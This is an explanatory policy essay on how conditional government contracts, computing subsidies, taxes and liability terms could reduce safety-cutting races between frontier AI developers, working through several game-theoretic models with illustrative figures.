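# Government contracts and subsidies conditioned on AI safety commitments as a way to reduce racing between developers

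## Why developers race and what a public payer can change

Governments usually attach terms when they buy software, fund research, lease out land or guarantee loans. Conditional support for AI safety extends this practice to the companies that train the most capable AI models ("developers"). A government offers a developer a benefit, such as a contract, a grant or computing power, in return for accepting binding safety terms. The purpose is to reduce racing, which means developing AI faster or less carefully than a developer would if it did not fear being overtaken by a rival. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri have proposed using government purchasing to reduce racing, and other researchers have modelled subsidies for careful developers.

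Developers can race only because making a system safe takes money or time or reduces its performance, a sacrifice usually called the safety tax. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can take weeks, and a rival may release its own model in the meantime. Filters that block requests for help with weapons also block some harmless ones. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse came at a reasonable cost to the company, but it was much less confident about the next ones. It quoted the research organisation RAND's assessment that the strictest security level on RAND's scale, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is "currently not possible". The safety tax may therefore become heavy later, even if it is light today.

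Suppose two developers each have a model ready and could spend three more months testing it. If both test, neither loses ground and the risk falls for everyone. If only one tests, the other takes its customers. Each does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does, so both release, even though both would have preferred that both test. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes this kind of pressure to deploy AI unsafely "despite this being in no one's best interest".

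A public payer needs to know whether it faces the true dilemma or a milder version. In the milder version, a developer may be willing to test for three months if it can be sure that its rival will too. It races only because it fears the rival won't, so reliable information about the rival might be enough to stop it. In the true dilemma, a developer would race ahead even if it knew its rival was being careful, and only a payment or a penalty will hold it back.

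Developers' public statements fit the milder version. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together. By September, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that AI development needs to slow down, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. These statements are weak evidence, though, because a company gives up nothing by blaming its rivals for its own pace.

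### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models racing as a game in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

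A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, µ, measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. When µ is large, a team gains little advantage by dropping all its precautions.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all of them choose the same s, and one considers shaving off a sliver ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now carries an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

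s = µ / (en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Extra teams lower safety because each team is then less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners, while the gain from cutting them stays the same.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up would have to drop to s − Δ. This is worthwhile only if s − Δ exceeds s(1 − e), the runner-up's payoff from letting the leader win. Even a well-meaning leader therefore can't set s above Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and this limit falls as the gap narrows.

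The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2, so that the whole range of skill is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

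Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, at µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

The effect of knowledge surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, the race is always safest when no developer knows how capable any of them is, including itself. Public knowledge is the most dangerous state in most of the range, though it is less dangerous than private knowledge when µ and e are both low. A funding term that makes developers publish how capable their models are could therefore intensify the race in this model. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy undermines the trust that agreements need.

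The model's main simplification is that there is one contest with one winner, and only the winner's precautions count. In practice, developers release AI systems every few months, and a careless runner-up can also do harm. The paper mentions other refinements it leaves out, such as unequal enmity between developers and a race that unfolds over time. The percentages are useful for comparing situations but should not be read as forecasts.

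### A developer loosens its commitments

Anthropic is the clearest recent case of competition weakening a safety commitment. From September 2023 it had a published policy that paired levels of AI capability with the safeguards each required, and it had said it would not train or deploy models without adequate ones. On February 24, 2026 it replaced this with a looser version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others pressed on, the company argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the recommendations on its own. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force from July 8, 2026, keeps the same reasoning.

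Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. It did drop the implied promise to pause, and it moved protection against theft by states from its commitments to its recommendations. A footnote in the old policy already let the company relax its standards if rivals did not keep similar ones. In their account, Anthropic used to start with high standards and could lower them if others were lax, whereas now it starts with lower standards and will raise them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Besides competition, Anthropic cited test results too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it pauses and reckless rivals do not, had not yet arisen.

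The most useful part for a public payer is an appendix in which Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make a strong case for safety, it will match their level of risk reduction, and will delay its own models until it can. This promise depends on evidence about Anthropic's rivals rather than on money.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly gives the company the right to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical of the industry, stating that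 all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises, or found ways past them, within two years.

### Pledges, laws and contracts

These policies are pledges with no legal force. Anthropic's board can approve a new version, as it did in February, and the company risks only its reputation. Pledges still influence what happens inside a company. Anthropic says its own pledge led staff to build better safeguards sooner than they otherwise would have.

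A law is the natural remedy for the prisoner's dilemma because it binds every developer within its reach, including unwilling ones, and so removes the advantage of refusing. The difficulty is passing a law that requires enough. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but ARI finds that none of them requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The gap is visible in OpenAI's documents, where one covers what California and the European Union require and another, the voluntary Preparedness Framework, includes practices that go beyond the law.

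A contract falls between the two. It binds only those who sign, and only to what they signed, but a court can enforce it. An agency that already has the power to buy or lend can often write new terms without waiting for a legislature. A developer may refuse, however, so the offer must leave it at least as well off signing as refusing (the participation condition). Once it has signed, it must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain (the compliance condition). Developers that refuse remain free to race, and they gain more from racing when those that sign are cautious. The original dilemma therefore recurs when developers decide whether to sign, which is the reason for letting the terms bind only if enough rivals also sign.

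Foreign rivals are even harder to bring under such conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a contest between the United States and China could weaken safety practices and regulation, although they do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

Some would say that conditional contracts and subsidies are too weak for the danger. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list ways for a government to calm competition between domestic companies without taking them over: common safety standards, inspections, central allocation of computing power, a cap on the number of firms, and profit sharing so that the winner does not take everything. A government could secure several of these by contract. Yet Barnett and Scher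 regard this light-touch approach as extremely unsafe and want governments to build the means to halt frontier development altogether. Contracts could still serve that goal, since Barnett and Scher also suggest that reporting requirements could prepare the way for a halt, and reporting is among the easier things to write into a contract.

### What a government has to offer

A purchase contract gives a developer revenue, and often a reputation that helps it sell to other customers. The government pays as the work proceeds, so it can stop paying. A grant is money the developer doesn't have to repay, typically for research it would not have funded itself. Subsidised computing power gives the developer time on the specialised chips used for training. Federal land gives the developer a site for a data centre, perhaps with faster permits or a connection to the grid, which mostly saves time.

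With a loan guarantee, the government promises a lender that it will repay the loan if the developer cannot, so the lender charges less interest. On a loan of $10 billion, a rate two percentage points lower saves the developer $200 million a year, while the government spends nothing unless the developer defaults. But a guarantee is hard to withdraw once the lender has relied on it, and land is hard to take back once a data centre has been built on it.

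Who gets the support also matters. The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no payer, but we can add one. Let b be a payment, measured against a value of 1 for a successful AI project, that a team receives only if no disaster occurs. If every team gets it, each has more to lose, and safety in the no-knowledge case rises to µ(1 + b)/(en). If only the winner gets it, safety becomes µ(1 + b)/(n(e + b)), which is lower than with no payment whenever e is below 1. For the five teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 2, whose risk was 20%, paying b = 0.25 to every team brings the risk to zero, while paying it only to the winner raises the risk to 33%. So a single large contract for whoever has the best model can make a race worse, unless its safety terms are strong enough to outweigh the larger prize. Paying each of the five teams b = 0.25, a quarter of what a team thinks transformative AI is worth, would probably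 take far more than any government's purchasing budget.

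## How large the payment must be

The payment must be at least large enough that signing leaves a developer no worse off than refusing, which is called the participation condition. To find this minimum, a government has to compare the developer's expected earnings with and without the terms, both of which depend on what the developer's rivals do.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, two equally skilled developers compete for a prize worth 100, and neither receives anything if a disaster occurs. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%, so each expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If both race, the risk is 30% and each expects 35. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time and the risk is 20%. The racer expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, and its careful rival expects 16.

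| What a developer expects | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 47.5 | 16 |
| If it races | 64 | 35 |

A developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing gains it 16.5 if the rival is careful and 19 if the rival also races. Both therefore race and expect 35 each, although they would expect 47.5 each if both were careful.

Suppose a government pays an amount P to any developer that is careful, whatever its rival does. (The example assumes that the government can tell who has been careful and that nobody cheats.) Care becomes the better choice against a careful rival once P exceeds 16.5, and against a racing rival once P exceeds 19. With a payment above 19, care is therefore the better choice in every case, and both developers sign.

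A payment between 16.5 and 19 has a less certain effect, because each developer will then do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is being careful or racing. A government could make this smaller payment work with a contract that binds each developer only if its rival signs too.

The timing of the payment also matters, because the figure of 19 assumes that the developer keeps the money even after a disaster. If a disaster would wipe out the payment, a careful developer facing a racer collects it only 80% of the time, so P must exceed 19/0.8 = 23.75.

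These sums all grow in proportion to the prize, so for a prize of V, the condition is P > 0.19V. A prize of $10 billion requires $1.9 billion for each developer, and a prize of $1 trillion requires $190 billion each. The public might still gain from paying this much. With a prize of 100, two payments of 19 cut the risk of disaster by 25 percentage points, which is worthwhile if a disaster would cost the public more than 38/0.25 = 152, or about one and a half times the prize. But few agencies have budgets that reflect the disasters they might prevent.

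The payment needed is very sensitive to how much racing helps. If a lone racer wins 60% of the time instead of 80%, its expected payoff is 48 and its careful rival's is 32, and the payment needed falls from 19 to 3. So a government might do better to spend some of the money on making safety work cheaper and faster, which shrinks the racer's advantage, than to spend it all on rewards for bearing the safety tax.

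### Public contracts beside private money

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced on July 14, 2025, that it had awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO 2025). The contracts run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden 2025). A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so a developer may receive less. Even if a developer received the full $200 million and all of it were profit, the payment would satisfy the condition in the worked example only for a prize below about $1.05 billion.

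Developers are competing for much more than $200 million. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), a report on the company's listing prospectus. Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026). At that rate, $200 million is little more than one day's revenue.

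The company's spending is on the same scale. One equipment lease commits it to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, so the Pentagon contract would cover roughly three days' rent. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at about $800 billion, or 4,000 times the value of the contract. A company is unlikely to commit that much without expecting to earn it back, which suggests that it sees a prize of at least hundreds of billions of dollars. The payment in the worked example, 19% of the prize, would then be far more than a purchasing office could pay.

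A contract is also worth less to a developer than its face value, because doing the work costs money. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter. At that margin, a $200 million contract would leave a surplus of about $22 million over two years, which has to outweigh the cost of the safety terms. The surplus could be larger if serving one more customer costs less than the average cost per customer.

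Government customers bring in only a small part of Anthropic's revenue. Early in 2026, the company projected public-sector revenue of nearly $500 million for the year, according to domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of February that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in total, which would have put the public share below 3%. Private sales then grew so quickly that $500 million is about 1.5% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months alone. The public share could still rise, since annualised public-sector revenue grew fourfold between December and January.

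Contracts of this size can still pay for cheap terms. A surplus of $22 million covers a term that requires $10 million of tests and delays nothing. But if a term delays a new model by three months, and the delay costs Anthropic even 5% of a quarter's revenue, the loss is $840 million. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do but, in line with its safety policy, won't slow down alone. A government would need to pay Anthropic little or nothing to accept the evaluators, but it probably could not afford to buy a slowdown from one developer at a time.

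### Benefits that may be worth more than cash

Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so another $200 million makes little difference to it. Benefits that a developer can't easily buy may be worth more to it than they cost the government.

Classified work is one example, since developers need official approval to enter that market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that, until early 2026, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Its models also reached the military through Palantir, another contractor, which used them in a digital mission control platform. A developer with such access can therefore earn more from defence work than its own contract pays.

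Good standing with the government also affects private sales. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's lawyer told a judge that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing, and that one had cut a $10 million contract to $5 million. The company's chief financial officer estimated the loss in 2026 revenue at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

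Anthropic was asking the court to act quickly, which gave it a reason to estimate the harm high, and its sales kept growing. But even the lower estimates exceed the profit on the contract. Anthropic still turned down the Pentagon's terms with both the contract and its standing at stake, so neither inducement is likely to win a concession on a term that a developer considers fundamental.

Faster access to electricity and land can also be worth more than a contract. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than cloud companies would supply. If a faster permit or grid connection let a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue open a data centre three months early, and this raised its capacity and sales by 10%, it would gain about $1.7 billion in revenue. Computing took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. At that rate, about $750 million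 would remain after computing costs, more than thirty times the estimated surplus on a Pentagon contract. But a developer can also use the extra computing power to race.

A loan guarantee that lowered the interest rate by two percentage points would save the borrower $2.5 billion a year on debt as large as Anthropic's $125 billion lease. The saving grows when lenders become nervous, so a guarantee gives a government more influence when credit is tight. Developers with little cash would value it most. A guarantee on $125 billion would cost the government an average of $625 million a year if the borrower had a 1% chance of defaulting each year and the government recovered half the money.

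Protection from liability may be the most valuable benefit a government can offer, because private insurers may be unable to provide it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A government could cap a developer's liability or promise to cover losses above a certain level.

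But liability is also a reason to be careful, and protection weakens it. Suppose that in the worked example a developer must pay damages of 100 if its AI causes a disaster. Racing alone now brings an expected 48 against 45 for care if the rival is careful, and 20 against 12 if the rival races. The payment needed falls from 19 to 8. The effect of legal protection then depends on who receives it:

| Who pays damages after causing a disaster | Payment needed to each careful developer |
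|---|---|
| Nobody | More than 19 |
| Any developer | More than 8 |
| Only a developer that raced | More than 4 |

Protecting only careful developers from liability halves the required payment, while protecting all developers more than doubles it. These figures overstate the effect of liability because a company can't pay more than it owns, so bankruptcy would spare a racing developer most of the damages from a large enough disaster.

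### Naudé and Dimitri's contest

A government can also change what developers expect to win. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, study this with an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays for its research and only one can win. The prize, worth 1, is an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can match human intelligence at any task. If two teams invest x₁ and x₂, the first team wins with probability

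p₁ = a₁x₁ / (b₁ + x₁ + x₂).

Here a₁ is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b₁ measures how difficult the research is for the team. Each unit of investment costs the team c₁. Each team wants the best possible chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money.

The first team breaks even when a₁/(b₁ + x₁ + x₂) = c₁, or when total investment reaches a₁/c₁ − b₁. Naudé and Dimitri call this number the team's competition coefficient. The team with the higher coefficient can keep investing beyond the point at which its rival would lose money, so the rival stays out. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = 1 for both teams, and costs of c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.125, the coefficients are 4 and 3. The first team then invests 4, wins 40% of the time and just breaks even, and the second team invests nothing.

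If the stronger team in the same example wants profit instead of the best chance of winning, it invests only 0.8, and the weaker team enters and invests 2.2. Total investment falls from 4 to 3 even though more teams are competing, so the number of competitors can be a poor guide to how hard they are racing.

Naudé and Dimitri consider a ban on the race infeasible and recommend taxes and public procurement instead. The team that wins the prize would pay a higher tax rate the less friendly its AI is to humanity. Procurement would create a second prize, which Naudé describes in the World Economic Forum's *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI* as an offer to buy a "less-than-best version". In their view, a government buyer could also require limits on the AI's autonomy and bring competing developers together. They cite the European Union's innovation partnerships,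 in which public buyers and selected firms work jointly on a solution. They also suggest that a coalition such as the EU should lead development, which they say would amount to nationalisation.

In the model's example, a 50% tax cuts the leading team's investment from 4 to 1.5 and its chance of winning from 40% to 30%. A tax above 80% stops it from investing at all. A second prize increases investment. If the prize is worth 0.4 and the team's technology allows at most a 50% chance of getting it, investment rises from 4 to 6, and the chance of reaching general intelligence rises to 43%. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge this effect and say it makes public control more urgent.

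The two measures could cancel out if a government used both. With a 40% tax on the main prize and the same second prize, the leading team invests 4, the same amount as with neither measure.

Teams in the model cannot choose how careful to be or cooperate with each other, so the claims that these measures would make AI safer and that coordination would bring benefits are assumptions. Naudé and Dimitri also suggest that a second prize could reduce the number of teams able to compete. In their basic contest, however, weaker teams stay out anyway, and a second prize can draw in a team where none would have entered. At a cost of 0.6 per unit, for example, nobody invests without the second prize and one team invests with it. The market also pays large second prizes already, since several developers earn billions from models that fall short of the final goal.

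Unlike the contest, the worked example includes a choice about safety, and it gives some support to the tax. Suppose the government takes a share of the prize from a developer that wins by racing and nothing from one that wins carefully. If the rival is careful, being careful is the better choice once the tax exceeds 26%. If the rival races, the tax must exceed 54%. A 55% tax therefore has the same effect as a payment of 19, but it costs the government only enforcement, and the amount taken grows automatically with the prize. However, a contract can't tax a developer that refuses to sign it, so the government would need legislation. It would also need a reliable way to tell careful winners from reckless ones.

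## When a subsidy lowers risk and when it raises it

The payments in the worked example go only to developers that take care, but many public subsidies have no such condition. Beijing's municipal government, for instance, gives firms that provide large AI models 100 million yuan a year in computing subsidies, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). A developer can use cheaper computing to make its models safer or more capable, so a subsidy like this can lower or raise the risk of disaster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled when each happens in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*.

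### The Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model

Developers in this model compete for one prize, worth 1. Each buys computing power and divides it between an amount x for performance and an amount y for safety. Its performance p and safety s are then

p = Bx^β and s = Ay^α / p^θ.

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance work, respectively. The exponent α measures how quickly safety improves with more computing. At α = 0.5, doubling the computing used for safety multiplies the odds by about 1.41. The exponent β measures the same thing for performance.

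The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so it is a version of the safety tax. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster. At θ = 0, performance doesn't affect those odds, and if θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low or negative for self-driving cars, because few people would buy an unsafe one.

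A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a cost d. Jensen and colleagues try two assumptions about who can cause a disaster. With independent risks, any developer can, whether or not it wins. Under the other assumption, only the winner can. If two developers are each 90% safe, the chance of no disaster is 81% with independent risks and 90% if only the winner can cause one.

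### Cheaper computing for everyone

If the developers are identical, raising the price of computing improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A subsidy lowers that price, so it improves safety only if θ is less than α/β.

Suppose a developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies its odds of being safe by 2^α. But its performance also rises by a factor of 2^β, which divides those odds by 2^(βθ). Together, these changes multiply the odds by 2^(α − βθ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, the factor is 0.71, and a developer that was 90% safe becomes about 86% safe. With θ = 0.5, the factor is 1.19, and the same developer becomes about 91% safe.

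These numbers illustrate the formula and are not an equilibrium, since a developer facing a lower price would also change how it divides its computing between performance and safety. Suppose two developers have independent risks, each is initially 95% safe, and each would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. Solving the model for θ = 2 shows that halving the price leads each to buy 65% more computing for performance and 119% more for safety, and the chance of no disaster falls only from 90.3% to 89.2%. With θ = 0.5, the chance rises to 91.2%.

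Nobody has a good estimate of θ for the most capable models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, in which helpful and harmless language models improved with size at similar rates. That is mildly encouraging, but training a chatbot to be harmless is a different problem from controlling a system that could cause a catastrophe. If the safety tax increases as models improve, a subsidy that lowers risk today could later raise it.

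### Which developer to subsidise

A government could also subsidise computing for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, provided the developers would lose something if a disaster happened. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to put most of its effort into performance. Smaller subsidies may not have this effect and can raise the risk.

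The table continues the example with θ = 2. The cost is what the government pays to cover the discount, as a share of the prize.

| Discount on computing | Chance of no disaster | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0% |
| 50% for both developers | 89.2% | 15% |
| 50% for one developer | 89.9% | 7% |
| 90% for one developer | 89.9% | 52% |
| 99% for one developer | 91.6% | 402% |

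Even a 90% discount leaves the race slightly more dangerous than no subsidy. At 99%, the favoured developer wins 79% of the time and uses 90% of its computing for safety, up from 43%, but the government pays four times what the prize is worth. These figures depend on θ, but the result about very large subsidies seems to have little practical use if the prize is comparable to the sums that developers are now investing. Jensen and colleagues also note that the result would not strictly hold for a developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake, rather than only to win.

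Suppose instead that one developer is more productive, getting more performance from the same computing. If θ is high, a given subsidy does more good, or less harm, when it goes to this developer. The subsidy widens its lead, so it has less reason to cut corners. Subsidising the weaker developer would narrow the gap and intensify the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In an example where one developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price, Jensen and colleagues found that helping the stronger developer is best at moderately high θ, while subsidising nobody is best at still higher θ.

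If θ is low, which developer to help depends on who can cause a disaster. With independent risks, helping the weaker developer is better, because a wider gap would push it to cut corners and its carelessness can cause a disaster even if it loses. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that a large contract for whoever has the best model can make a race worse. Such a contract raises the reward for winning, while cheaper computing for a developer that is already ahead lets it win with less effort.

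Jensen and colleagues found that a government should subsidise the more careful developer in one extreme case, where only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer is convinced that safety is almost trivially easy. When the two disagree only moderately about how hard safety is, subsidising the overconfident one can be safer.

The result is also less reliable if "careful" means that a developer considers a disaster more costly. If one developer in the example loses twice as much as the other in a disaster, the chance of no disaster is 91.7% without a subsidy. Halving the price for the more careful developer lowers it to 91.4%, and halving it for the less careful one lowers it to 91.5%. The difference is tiny but counterintuitive. It arises because the careful developer uses part of the help to compete harder and its rival cuts back on safety to keep up, whereas the careful developer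 hardly reacts when its rival is subsidised. Under other assumptions, for instance if safety work is much more productive, subsidising the careful developer can be better.

Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of these findings algebraically, so they solved the model by computer at many chosen points and kept the claims that held at every point tested. The model also assumes that developers all choose once, at the same time, and that none can enter or leave the race.

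Whether a subsidy lowers risk may depend heavily on the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. It can also lower the risk of disaster when there are few firms, but it raises that risk once the number of firms passes a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from the technology's arrival, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway. Dziuda suggests, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a government could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A subsidy that attracts new developers would work against that limit.

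### Subsidies with conditions

Jensen and colleagues modeled unconditional subsidies. They did not study the effect of offering a developer cheaper computing only if it commits to a level of safety, and left that question to later work.

Their equations allow a simple test of one condition, that developers use the discounted computing only for safety. In the example with θ = 2, a 50% discount for both developers raises the chance of no disaster from 90.3% to 91.3% under this condition, but lowers it to 89.2% without the condition. The condition also reduces the government's cost from 15% of the prize to about 6%. The developers still race harder, and each buys 18% more computing for performance at full price. The calculation assumes that the government can tell safety work from other work, but developers would have good reason to blur the distinction.

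Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled a similar condition on a larger scale. Three developers must each devote a fixed share of their computing to safety, but they can go as fast as they like. Raising that share from 5% to 25% reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because the developers also raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. Adding a common speed limit to the 25% safety share would reduce the risk to 4.1%. The starting risk of 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario. The modeled developers also gain nothing from serving customers, so they give up that work for research more readily than a real company would. Even so, the direction of the effect suggests that a contract term that fixes the safety share without limiting speed may lose part of its benefit.

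A payment for a particular safety act can also backfire. In Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a developer finds evidence of a dangerous ability in its own model and can publish a warning. The warning lets others prepare defences, but it also gives a rival some evidence that the developer has made progress, and the rival may speed up. Over much of the range Ding studies, doubling the developer's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one leads the rival to speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often.

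The best subsidy is therefore limited, and sometimes it is zero. Suppose the defences triggered by a warning cut the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points, while a rival's acceleration adds 5. In Ding's equations, the risk is lowest when a fifth of warnings provoke the rival. Once more than two fifths do so, the warnings increase the risk. A developer with a lot to lose from an accident may already report often enough without being paid. Ding also found that when preventing an accident is a developer's only reason to report, its warnings always reduce the risk, because it would stay silent if they didn't. This is no longer guaranteed when the developer is paid to report.

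*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) covers contracts that combine payments with random inspections, but it does not model a race. If inspections become more expensive, the payer does best to inspect less often and pay more for compliance. A model of conditional computing subsidies would need to combine this kind of contract with Jensen and colleagues' race model.

### Rewards and penalties

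A penalty for carelessness can create the same incentive as a reward for care, but the two can have different side effects. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares them in a model of a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which costs money and lets it advance one step, or skips them and advances s steps (s > 1). The first to finish gets a large prize, which they share if they tie. A developer that wins without precautions loses everything with probability r. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

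Two careless developers finish s times as fast as two careful ones, but they keep their winnings only with probability 1 − r. The developers as a group therefore do better by being careful when s(1 − r) is less than 1, which means r is above 1 − 1/s.

Developers become careful without intervention only if the risk is even higher. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, and gets it s times as fast. If both types of rival are equally common, a careless developer earns on average 3s(1 − r) times as much as a careful one, so careful developers earn more only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). When r is between this threshold and the lower one, developers would be better off if all were careful, but they end up careless.

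In this model, a careful developer can penalise a careless rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or reward a careful rival by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the developer that takes it. The table gives the results for s = 1.5.

| Risk to a careless winner | Better for the developers as a group | Without incentives | Penalties | Rewards |
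|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Careless | Can suppress useful speed | Do no harm |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Careless | Usually work better | Work if the boost far exceeds its cost |
| Above 78% | Care | Careful | Make no difference | Make no difference |

Penalties work over a wider range than rewards because a penalty strong enough to stop a careless rival completely gives careful developers the advantage throughout the middle range, even if it slows the developer imposing it by just as much. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient (by g) more than they slow the giver (by k). Careful developers then have the advantage over careless ones when r is above 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s). With g = 3 and k = 1.5, this threshold falls from 78% to 44%. However, developers that give rewards remain rare because they do worse than careful ones that accept rewards and give none.

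A government could avoid this problem by providing the rewards itself, because no developer would then have to slow down to help another. But the model treats rewards as extra development speed, so they resemble computing power more than cash. They make careful developers faster, which is a drawback for anyone who wants development as a whole to slow down.

Penalties over-regulate when they are strong, cost little to impose and target a low risk, because they stop developers from moving quickly when speed would benefit them all. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and that penalties may be better once it is clearly high.

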